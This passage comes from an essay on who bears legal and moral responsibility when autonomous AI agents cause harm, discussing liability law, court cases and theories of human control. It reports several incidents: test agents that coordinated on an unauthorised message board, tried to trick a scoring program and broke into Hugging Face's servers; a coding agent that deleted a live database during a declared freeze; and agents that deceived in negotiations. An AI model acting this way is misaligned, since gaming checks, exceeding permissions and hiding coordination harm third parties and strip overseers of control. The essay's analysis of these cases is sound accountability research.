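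The directive also covers only some kinds of loss. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers damage to natural persons, not companies. This includes injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so the directive would not help someone whose only loss was a missing deposit.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims whose claims depend on fault. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* reports that it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. The Commission concluded that governments were unlikely to agree on the proposal and withdrew it on 6 October 2025 (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals*, 2025). Victims who cannot use the product rules must therefore rely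 on national negligence law.

### Employers and agents

Vicarious liability is the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs. If it also applied to AI agents, an operator could be liable for a mistake it had no way to foresee.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the reasoning behind this rule suits AI well. An employer who gives an employee more discretion takes a bigger risk, and they think a company takes a similar risk when it gives an AI a broad instruction such as "negotiate the best available terms". On this view, an AI agent's autonomy is a reason to hold the company liable.

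The rule that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs does not fit AI perfectly. It normally requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong, and an AI has no legal duties to break. The wrong must also fall within the scope of the job. An employer is liable if a delivery driver hits a cyclist on his round, but usually not if he robs a bank. An agent that hacks a gym's computer system to get its user a place is more like a driver who speeds to finish his deliveries, because it is still doing its job, though badly. It is less clear how to treat an agent that abandons its task to pursue something else.

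A company can also be bound by what its representatives tell customers. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy required customers to request the discount before flying. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812.02 in damages and fees. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes the tribunal's view that it "makes no difference" whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot.

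*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weak precedent for more autonomous systems. The chatbot misstated a policy that Air Canada had written and could easily have checked, and a small-claims ruling in Canada does not bind other countries' courts. But the case does show that a company gains little by claiming that its software is a separate entity.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that recruitment software from the company Workday rejected his job applications because of his race, age and disabilities. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed him to argue that Workday itself was an agent, in the legal sense, of the employers who used its software, since they had allegedly delegated rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action on age discrimination. Neither ruling decided whether the software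 discriminated. The argument is useful to victims because they can use it to bring a claim against the software's supplier without requiring a court to treat the software as an employee.

### California bars one excuse

California has written the principle of the Air Canada case into statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026).

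This has a limited effect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used the excuse successfully, and its analysis says plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version of the bill, fearing it would keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The final statute expressly allows this evidence.

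Under California's AB 316, a developer may not argue that the AI caused the harm by itself, but it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. Matthias's argument depends on this second claim. The law does not make a company liable for an accident that reasonable care would not have prevented. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) concludes that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models.

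### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws, in what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment. OpenAI had not told anyone to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they began looking for ways to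 trick the program that scored the test. These efforts led to the attack, in which about 700 agents took part.

Hugging Face has described the break-in as an attempt to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. They also found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The agents were therefore aware of some limit, though this does not show that they understood the attack as a wrong against Hugging Face.

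The damage was fairly small. Hugging Face says that the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other models, datasets or applications that customers use. Even so, the case tests each of the legal routes.

Product liability would not help Hugging Face much. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says the main model involved was internal and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI was experimenting with these agents, not selling them to a customer. The EU directive would also require the claimant to be a natural person, which Hugging Face is not.

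Employers' liability for what their employees do would fit better if the law extended it to AI. The agents were trying to score well on a test OpenAI had set, though by means it had not allowed. Employers have sometimes had to pay when a salesman lied to win a sale, and the agents' conduct looks similar.

Negligence is the most natural claim, and it depends on what OpenAI should have expected. OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into software, and the obvious danger of such a test is that a model will break into something outside it. One of the investigators, an expert on AI risk, wrote an essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), so a court might hesitate to say that OpenAI should have predicted the attack. But OpenAI did not need to predict that hundreds of agents would organise themselves, only that a model might break out of the test.

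OpenAI may also have had warnings. According to Greenblatt, the company has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If its staff knew this before July, they had a reason to check whether the agents in the test were really separate from one another. If they learned only afterwards, the question is whether they should have looked sooner.

METR explained why the agents acted as they did but did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so its investigation cannot settle whether the company took reasonable care.

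### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Huo (2026) reports that the state calls an attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If many of these happened before July, they would be strong evidence that the company knew the risk. Later incidents would be more relevant to how open it was with the public.

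California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both claims mainly concern what OpenAI did, so the state does not have to show that the agents' acts were legally the company's own. The state is not suing for damage to Hugging Face, and it is unclear how much AB 316 adds here, since the statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which would fit a lawsuit by Hugging Face better.

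The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each user OpenAI had misled as a separate violation, the total could be enormous. The orders may matter more than the penalties because they would apply before the next accident.

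OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If every laboratory has the problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors, but it would also find it harder to say that it did not know about the risk. Courts can also find that a whole industry has been careless, so matching its competitors would not necessarily protect OpenAI.

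### An agent without legal status

A human who broke into Hugging Face's servers could face criminal charges. But criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. Gervais and Nay try to deal with cases like this without treating the AI as either a mere tool or a person. They call it a "phantom agent" because its actions have legal effects but it cannot itself bear responsibility.

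Their argument starts from what intent does in law. Courts cannot see into anyone's mind, so they infer intent from conduct. They also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that a court can treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the AI really intends anything. They separate three matters that arguments about AI tend to mix up:

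- **status:** whether the AI is a legal person with rights
- **attribution:** whose act the law should treat the AI's conduct as
- **governance:** how liability, regulation and insurance should manage the risk

A court can attribute an AI's conduct to a company even if the AI has no legal status. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat that conduct as intentional: how independently the system acted, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design led people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky or vulnerable the setting was.

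The OpenAI agents would score highly on the first two factors. The fourth is odd, because an act does not become more intentional when nobody can explain it. A court may have good reason to draw conclusions against a company that cannot explain its own system, since the company would otherwise benefit from its ignorance, but that is a rule about evidence rather than a test of intent.

Gervais and Nay also ran experiments to find out what companies can be expected to know. In 50 trials with repeated setbacks, AI agents sometimes gave up but never switched to a different objective. In a separate experiment, negotiating agents sometimes used deception. Gervais and Nay argue that as such evidence accumulates, companies will find it harder to call an agent's misconduct a freak accident.

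This could make a company's managers criminally reckless, meaning that they consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Someone can be reckless without foreseeing exactly how the harm will happen. Managers could not excuse themselves by avoiding tests that might reveal a system's dangers, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Gervais and Nay also suggest new offences for releasing an AI in a way that recklessly endangers others, whether or not anyone gets hurt. They are right to want criminal law used sparingly, because managers can know that agents are persistent without knowing that a particular agent is likely to commit a crime.

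In every version of the proposal, the sanction falls on people or companies. The AI's autonomy affects how a court interprets their conduct but does not shift responsibility from them to the machine. This is consistent with the moral case for human accountability, so an operator would not have a better excuse if the agent were more capable.

### Electronic persons

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a different solution, a legal status that might make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". An electronic person could in principle own money and pay for the damage it caused. The EU did not adopt the idea.

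Gervais and Nay reject AI personhood because it could shift blame away from the people who have real control, and because an AI can easily turn into a "different" person. They also discuss the more modest view that legal personhood is only a bundle of rules and need not imply moral standing. They reply that calling the AI a person adds nothing if the rules can apply directly to developers, operators and users.

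A more practical objection to making an AI a legal person is that it may not have the money to compensate victims. Gervais and Nay note that under the law of several American states, an AI can already run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company is a legal person, so a victim can sue it. But if it has only $500 in the bank, she will usually get no more than that, since its owners do not have to pay its debts. An electronic person with no assets would leave her in the same position. Compulsory insurance could solve this, but the law could require an operator to buy it without making its AI a person.

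### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties directly. An agent would have to obey important parts of the law, such as criminal and constitutional law, and its designers would build it to refuse illegal orders. It would not need to have rights in return. The proposal is mainly for high-stakes settings, especially government, where officials might otherwise use obedient AI agents to break the law without the many human subordinates whose cooperation they once needed.

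Suppose a minister tells an AI agent to destroy records that a court has demanded. Under present law, the minister has a duty not to give the order, but the agent has no duties. The proposal would require the agent to refuse, as a human official must.

Giving an AI agent legal duties of its own is the legal treatment that comes closest to recognising partial agency. An agent can follow a duty only if it can recognise what the law requires and act on it, which is part of being answerable, but it need not be a fitting target of punishment. Such duties would also remove one obstacle to treating an operator like an employer, because an AI with legal duties could commit a legal wrong, and its operator might then have to pay for it.

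But if the agent destroyed the records anyway, neither a fine nor retraining would clearly punish it. To be effective, a court's sanctions would have to apply to the minister who gave the order and to anyone who knowingly supplied an agent that would obey it. The agent's duty would serve as a standard for judging its design and behaviour, and people would face the consequences of a breach.

Herbosch, who also works at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks present agents are enough like ordinary products that existing law can handle them with some adjustments. He allows that courts may eventually need to pay more attention to the agent's own behaviour. The two positions are compatible, since a duty to obey the law could become part of what people expect from a safe product.

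### When several companies' agents cause one harm

All of the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so a plaintiff would know which company to sue without working out which of the 700 agents did what. Identifying the right company is harder when the agents come from different companies. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Srinivasan argues that current law still assumes a single AI system with an identifiable developer, deployer and user.

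Suppose the bookkeeping agent asks another company's agent to confirm the tenant's identity, and that agent gets her telephone number from a third company's agent. Each does something reasonable with the information it has, but together they send her deposit to a fraudster, and no person chose this combination of agents.

Srinivasan explains why each of the usual rules is hard to apply here. The law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer picked the parts in advance, but the bookkeeping agent picked its partners while working. An employer's liability requires someone who authorised the agent's acts, but the software firm may not know that the third agent was involved. To hold the companies jointly liable, courts would need to know what each agent contributed, and there may be no record of what the agents told one another. AB 316 prevents each company from blaming its AI's autonomy,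 but not from blaming the other two companies.

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handover between agents and a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer. Legislators would also have to choose a rule for dividing the loss. Suppose the letting agency has repaid the tenant and wants its £1,000 back, and a court finds the bookkeeping firm 50% at fault, the identity firm 30% and the telephone firm 20%. Suppose also that the telephone firm is bankrupt.

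| Rule | What the letting agency can recover |
|---|---|
| Proportional fault | £500 from the bookkeeping firm and £300 from the identity firm |
| Joint and several liability | The full £1,000 from either solvent firm, which can then seek a contribution from the other |
| Presumption against the firm whose agent coordinated the task | Up to £1,000 from the bookkeeping firm, less whatever it can prove was another firm's responsibility |

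The presumption seems the best of these when the records are poor. The bookkeeping firm let its own agent work with agents it didn't know, even though it did not choose the other two. It could have limited the agent to approved partners, kept a log and agreed by contract who would pay for mistakes, none of which a victim can do. A small firm that relied on a large laboratory's false assurances could use them to rebut the presumption, which would otherwise be unfair to it.

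### Should liability be strict?

Strict liability is the most direct answer to the problem of unforeseen acts because it does not depend on fault, so the victim no longer has to show that anyone should have foreseen them. The refund service illustrates what would change under strict liability. The table assumes that courts can measure costs and risks accurately and that the software firm spends no more than it has to.

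| | Name check costs 5p | Name check costs 15p |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The firm buys the check, and the victims bear £2,000 a year in losses | The firm skips the check, and the victims bear £20,000 |
| Strict liability | The firm buys the check and pays the victims £2,000 | The firm skips the check and pays the victims £20,000 |

The firm takes the same precautions under both rules, which differ only in who bears the remaining loss. In practice, though, courts often cannot tell what a precaution would have cost or whether it would have worked, so a firm might skip even the 5p check, expecting that nobody can prove negligence. Strict liability avoids this because the firm pays whether or not it was negligent, and it knows its own costs better than any court. It also gives the firm a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of, and to stop using the agent where it does more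 harm than good.

Herbosch would extend strict liability to some harms caused by poor training data, by treating bad data like a manufacturing defect. Developers are usually in the best position to prevent such harms and can spread the cost through their prices. But all training data are imperfect, so a court would have to decide how bad the data must be to count as defective, which could bring back the question of reasonable care.

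He also gives reasons for caution about holding developers strictly liable. New technology can benefit people who never pay for it, as when self-driving cars gradually become safer for everyone. A developer that must pay for all of the harm but can charge for only some of the benefit may abandon a useful product. Strict liability could also make users less careful. If someone replaces their lawyer with a chatbot despite clear warnings not to, it seems wrong to make the chatbot's maker pay for all of the resulting harm.

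The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security, although it is harder for victims to prove while people are still working out what reasonable AI safety involves.

The case for strict liability is strongest when the victim is a stranger who had no say in the risk and gained nothing from it. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and could not have priced the risk. The case is weaker when a doctor chooses to rely on a tool knowing how often it is wrong. A sensible rule might therefore make companies strictly liable to outsiders and let them settle by contract, within limits, what they owe their own customers. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance or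 a shared compensation fund for harms whose causes are too hard to prove. Insurers would have to allow for many claims at once, because thousands of agents can run on one model and may all make the same mistake on the same day.

Strict liability can also make it easier for a company to avoid saying what went wrong. In a negligence case, the victim's lawyers have to find out what the company knew and which precautions it rejected. A company that owes the money regardless of fault can pay quickly, and the victim may never learn whether the harm was an accident or somebody ignored a warning.

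## What control must people have before it is fair to hold them accountable?

Strict liability can make a company pay for harm it had no way to prevent, but it is unfair to blame someone who had no real chance to change what happened. A real chance requires the authority to act, enough information, the skill to use it and enough time. A person doesn't need all of these at the moment of the harm. A manager who sets an AI agent to work on Friday evening can be to blame for what it does on Saturday morning, if he could have understood the risk and limited it before he went home.

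### The person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had little control over such a system. According to an account of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. This can happen without anyone intending it.

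The letting agency could create one by accident. Suppose the clerk has to approve every refund the bookkeeping agent proposes. One Friday she gets 400, and her screen shows each tenant's name and the amount but not where the account number came from. Her name is on every payment, including one to a fraudster that she could not have spotted from the screen.

The best-known real case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018. The car was driving itself and its sensing system failed, but the operator on board was supposed to take over. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci described it in 2021, the legal process blamed the operator, who could have stopped the car but didn't.

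Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider this too simple. Uber had decided to test features on public roads before they were safe, so it could develop them faster. Arizona's authorities had allowed the tests because they wanted to attract technology companies. Both decisions helped determine how the car behaved that night. It therefore seems fair to give Uber and the state some of the blame, and to expect both to explain their choices to Herzberg's relatives and the public.

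The operator was only partly a moral crumple zone, since she could have braked. But her job was to watch a car that mostly drove itself and to react within moments when it failed. How much blame she deserves depends partly on whether an ordinary careful person could do that job for a whole shift. If most people's attention would have wandered, whoever designed the job is mainly at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that drivers become scapegoats when nobody has properly studied or trained their ability to do what the system requires of them.

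### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" began as a slogan in the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments supported it, but nobody had a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

They argue that it is not enough to have a person "in the loop". Someone whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop. So is someone who can adjust one part of a process but not the part that matters, or who badly misjudges what the machine can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions instead, both necessary:

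- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and can also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

To test for tracking, one asks what the system would have done if the reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but someone noticed that most of the wolves were standing in snow. The program was tracking the background rather than the animal, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

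Whose reasons a system should track depends on the setting. A self-driving car should follow traffic laws even if its passenger is in a hurry. Control also does not guarantee good behaviour. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon still tracks her reasons, and she is plainly to blame.

Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will allow for them. The commanders know that they will answer for its use, but poor training has led them to overestimate it. Nobody both understands the weapon and recognizes their own responsibility for its use, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap. That conclusion seems too quick, because somebody decided to give the weapon to commanders without training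 them properly. That person may well be to blame, even if the commanders are not.

Neither condition requires anybody to approve each action. A commander can have enough control by planning an attack properly, even if she is far away when it happens, but she must be able to do that planning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war crimes prosecutor, Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to obey the law in that place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take control of it. A procedure that names the general as responsible does not give her the ability to judge these things.

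Van den Hoven had earlier discussed a similar duty for airline pilots, who should check before take-off that the cockpit's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Pilots cannot inspect everything themselves, so the designers have a duty to make the check possible. The same division of labour suits AI agents, because their users often have to rely on what the developer and operator tell them.

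### One instruction, nine hours of work

Suppose the letting agency's manager tells the bookkeeping agent at six on Friday evening to return every deposit that is due. The agent works through 300 tenancies in nine hours while nobody watches. One tenant's account number had changed the day before because of an email.

The software firm can check for tracking by testing whether the agent would stop if the email were forged, and whether it would wait if the tenant and landlord were still arguing about a broken window. Reasons can also change while the agent is working. If the tenant calls at eight to say that someone has taken over her email account, something has to stop the payment.

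Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the tracking condition to the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules, not only to the agent, so a night telephone line with the power to pause payments would help to meet it. The firm could also simplify the agent's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars their own lanes if they cannot cope with cyclists. Similarly, the firm could let the agent pay only into accounts that tenants confirmed in person when they moved in.

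Tracing could fail here as it did with the weapon. The firm's engineers know that the agent accepts emailed changes to account numbers, but they assume that agencies check them. The manager knows that tenants will blame him for mistakes, but he assumes that the agent checks the changes. A clear warning during set-up, with an option to hold changed accounts until Monday, would give him both kinds of understanding. If he then ignored the warning, it would be fair to blame him.

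The manager's instruction alone does not give him control. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database although the user had declared a freeze on all changes. The vendor responded by separating test data from live data, improving its means of undoing changes and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Ghanem recommends that an accountable person decide in advance which actions an agent may take at its own speed. These should be actions that people can reverse soon enough, and all others should require approval. A transfer to a fraudster is hard to reverse, so payments to new accounts should require approval.

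The table shows how tracking and tracing relate to the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish, using this example and that of a state benefits agency.

| Gap | What tracking contributes | What tracing contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Identifies everyone whose goals shaped the agent, such as a firm that put speed before checks | Gives somebody a fair chance to prevent the harm, so that there is neither a scapegoat nor an avoidable accident with nobody to blame |
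| Moral accountability | Shows who else owes the tenant an explanation | Requires the manager to understand the agent well enough to explain why he used it |
| Public accountability | Shows which officials' aims a benefits system follows | Requires officials, and not only their contractors, to understand and explain the system |
| Active responsibility | Helps designers notice conflicts between goals before the work starts | Gives people the knowledge, skill and motivation to do their part |

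Tracing matters more in deciding whether it is fair to hold people accountable, because it concerns what they can actually do. Tracking mostly widens the search for people who ought to have that control.

Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, objects that a person can have meaningful control without exercising any judgement. A firm trains a hiring system on its old records to predict who will be a "high performer". The recruiter can reject any recommendation, and the firm can name her as the person who decided. But she never considers whether the firm's idea of a high performer is a good one, and Walton thinks nobody else has either.

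This is a fair criticism of a firm that treats a name on a form as control. It does less damage to the tracing condition, which already requires moral understanding. Somebody also chose the old records and the label "high performer", even if they gave the choice little thought. The people who set that standard should defend it, and the recruiter should answer for relying on it.

### Gaps in control

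Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that responsibility gaps exist, but they think meaningful human control is a good remedy for control gaps. An agent has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. It has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or, if it is incapable of moral control, ought to imitate.

In practice, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use risk to judge whether someone has a control gap. In their example, a drunk driver has one even if he gets home without hitting anyone, because the risk was unacceptable, while a careful driver has none. The acceptable risk can differ between kinds of agent, and they think it may be lower for machines. People may forgive a tired human for a lapse that they would not forgive in a machine whose designers could have prevented it.

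They propose a "duty of moral control", a duty to ensure that an agent can meet its other duties. For machines, this duty falls on the people they call enablers, including designers, manufacturers and regulators. Enablers who leave a control gap open are directly to blame for the gap and indirectly for any accident it causes. Enablers can close the gap in four ways.

| Way to close the gap | Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's version | For the refund service |
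|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | Turn the machine into an agent that can respond to moral reasons | Train the agent to recognise and respect the tenant's interests |
| Meaningful human control | Let operators understand the machine and step in | Show the clerk where each account number came from |
| Safety engineering | Put barriers around the machine, as when sensors at a building site's entrance check for helmets | Block payments to accounts changed in the past week |
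| Social control | Restrict where people may use the machine, as when drones must stay away from built-up areas | Forbid agents to release deposits while a dispute is open |

The last two methods reduce how much moral control the machine needs. For example, a bookkeeping agent that can pay only confirmed accounts has less need to recognise fraud.

This approach has a practical advantage over looking for someone to blame, because an engineer can find a control gap before anyone gets hurt. But people still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, as they do with bridges. Enablers can also leave a dangerous gap open through no fault of their own, for example if nobody could yet have known that agents can be tricked by a certain kind of email. So Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's claim that a machine's control gap will be due to a failure by its enablers isn't always true.

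### Where an answerable system falls

An AI that was answerable but not accountable would have much of a moral agent's control without being a fitting target of blame. It could still close a control gap, and it would do so without taking over anybody's accountability. If it stopped suspicious payments as reliably as it should, for example, the risk would be acceptable whether or not anyone could blame it for a mistake.

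It could also help with the duty of moral control. An agent could pass a doubtful payment to the clerk, just as a good trainee recognizes when a case is too difficult and asks for help. The enablers would still have to check that the agent did this at the right times, since an agent that misjudges its own limits will not ask for help when it needs it. The agents researchers have tested respond to moral reasons only some of the time, and their accounts of their own conduct are unreliable. For now, people who deploy them need the other three methods as well.

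### The Accountability Horizon

A recent mathematical argument suggests that good design may not always be enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, consider groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For example, the bookkeeping agent might propose payments, the clerk might correct some of them, and a second agent might use her corrections to rewrite the first agent's rules. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that if the agents in such a loop are autonomous enough, nobody can divide responsibility for the results fairly. They assume that a fair division has to meet four requirements, or axioms:

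- **Attributability:** nobody has a share of responsibility for an outcome unless they helped to cause it. (This is a narrower idea than an act's expressing someone's aims or character.)
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party has a share that is more than trivial.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

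They measure an AI's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. One is how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let A be the lowest score of any AI in the loop, and n the number of members, human and artificial. The proof then has four steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on what the members of the loop do, so nobody outside it can have a share.
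2. To foresee such an outcome, each member has to predict what an autonomous AI will do, so no member can give it a probability above 1 − A.
3. The members' shares therefore add up to n × (1 − A) at most.
4. The shares must add up to 1, which is impossible if A is greater than 1 − 1/n.

For a loop of three, the limit on A is two-thirds. If A is 0.7, each member's share can be at most 30%, so the three shares total at most 90% and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's invented examples, a financial trading system scores 0.621, just under the limit, and a hospital system scores 0.175. If officials review an AI's drafts but the AI does not adapt to their responses, there is no loop, so the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the AI is.

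The second step is doubtful. People can often predict a type of outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. If an agent gambles with a company's money, people may be unable to predict its next bet, but anyone can see that the agent will probably lose money. The appendix accounts for how likely the outcome was anyway, but the main theorem does not, so the proof does not cover harms that were likely all along.

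The foreseeability axiom is also much too strict. Suppose a drunk driver has a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone on the way home, and does. Under the axiom, his share of the responsibility cannot exceed 0.01%. The other 99.99% would have to go to other people, even though he may be the only one at fault and no AI is involved. By the standards of courts and ordinary morality, a risk only has to be foreseeable enough to call for precautions, and someone who ignores it can be fully to blame.

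This also affects the other half of the argument. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a fair division always exists below the limit, but their proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is usually not true for rare accidents. Tests on 3,000 computer-generated groups agreed with the theorem, but they could only show that the program followed the formula.

Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed sum and leaves no room for blameless accidents. Zimmerman's example of the two assassins gives reason to doubt that the sum is fixed. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness by arguing that an unassigned share of responsibility looks the same as a failure of governance. They also show that requiring less than 100% of responsibility to be assigned only raises the limit. But they accept that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole.

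The axioms allow an AI to hold a share of the responsibility. In a loop of one person and two AIs where A is 0.6, the theorem allows a fair division, but the person's share can be at most 40%, so at least 60% must go to the machines. If the machines are at best answerable, no one can enforce accountability for their share. On these axioms, human accountability therefore becomes a problem well below the limit.

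Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that an organisation must give up one of three things: highly autonomous agents, shares of responsibility based on causation and foresight, or a complete division of responsibility. The last is the easiest to give up. Their advice about loops is still sensible, because it is hard to say who caused what when agents keep adapting to their reviewers. A firm can avoid some of this difficulty by not letting an agent adjust to a reviewer's reactions during the same job.

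### What records and identifiers can restore

If several agents work together, people may not know which one made the mistake. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, cite a benchmark on which the best methods using a language model as a judge identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Ordinary logs are designed for fixing bugs, and a company facing a lawsuit can dispute who wrote an entry or whether entries are missing.

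Du and Chen's system, Audita, makes each agent sign its messages with a cryptographic key and list the earlier messages it acted on. It stores this information in a record that nobody can change without leaving evidence. After an accident, it reruns the events without a particular message to see whether the harm would still have happened. It also compares each agent's conduct with duties that the operator registered in advance.

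Audita's responsibility scores can add up to more than 1. Its formula gives two commands a score of 1 each if both were necessary for the harm, and one-half each if either alone would have caused it. This is closer to Zimmerman's view than to Tibebu and Shemtaga's completeness axiom.

In tests on teams of agents solving maths problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. In 138 of 145 failures, the agent that made the original mistake and an agent with a duty to combine the others' answers properly had both contributed. A method that identifies only one culprit would have missed this. Du and Chen also simulated 300 accidents for which nobody was to blame. Audita never blamed anyone, but the language models always did, even though they could answer "none".

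Records like these would help the tenant a good deal, because they could show that the new account number came from another company's agent and that the bookkeeping agent relied on it. But Audita assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, that nobody steals a key, and that the software can repeat its work exactly. Many commercial models cannot repeat their work exactly, so rerunning them would give only statistical evidence.

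The result also depends on which duties people have registered. When Du and Chen changed the standard of conduct but kept the facts the same, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. Someone still has to decide whether a bookkeeping agent has a duty to phone the tenant.

A signature identifies the agent that sent a message but not necessarily the company behind it. The agent also needs an identifier that links it to a developer or operator, as Srinivasan proposes, so that the tenant knows whom to ask. Records and identifiers can therefore provide missing information afterwards, and people who know about them may take more care. But they cannot make it fair to blame a clerk who could not have stopped the payment.

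### How well do people catch an AI's mistakes?

Companies often respond to these problems by asking a person to check the AI's work. Ghanem reviews research that casts doubt on whether this achieves much by itself. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people who monitor a usually reliable system become complacent. This happened to both experts and novices, and training and instructions did little to prevent it. In another study, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to think their code was secure.

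Reliable automation makes the reviewer's job harder in another way. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out four decades ago that the better a system is, the less practice people get at dealing with its failures, and the more difficult the remaining failures tend to be. Most of this research is older than today's AI agents, but they are more capable and much faster, so there is little reason to expect them to be easier to check.

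A second check also helps less if it fails in the same cases as the first. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from research on software reliability:

rate of missed errors = (average error rate × average miss rate) + covariance

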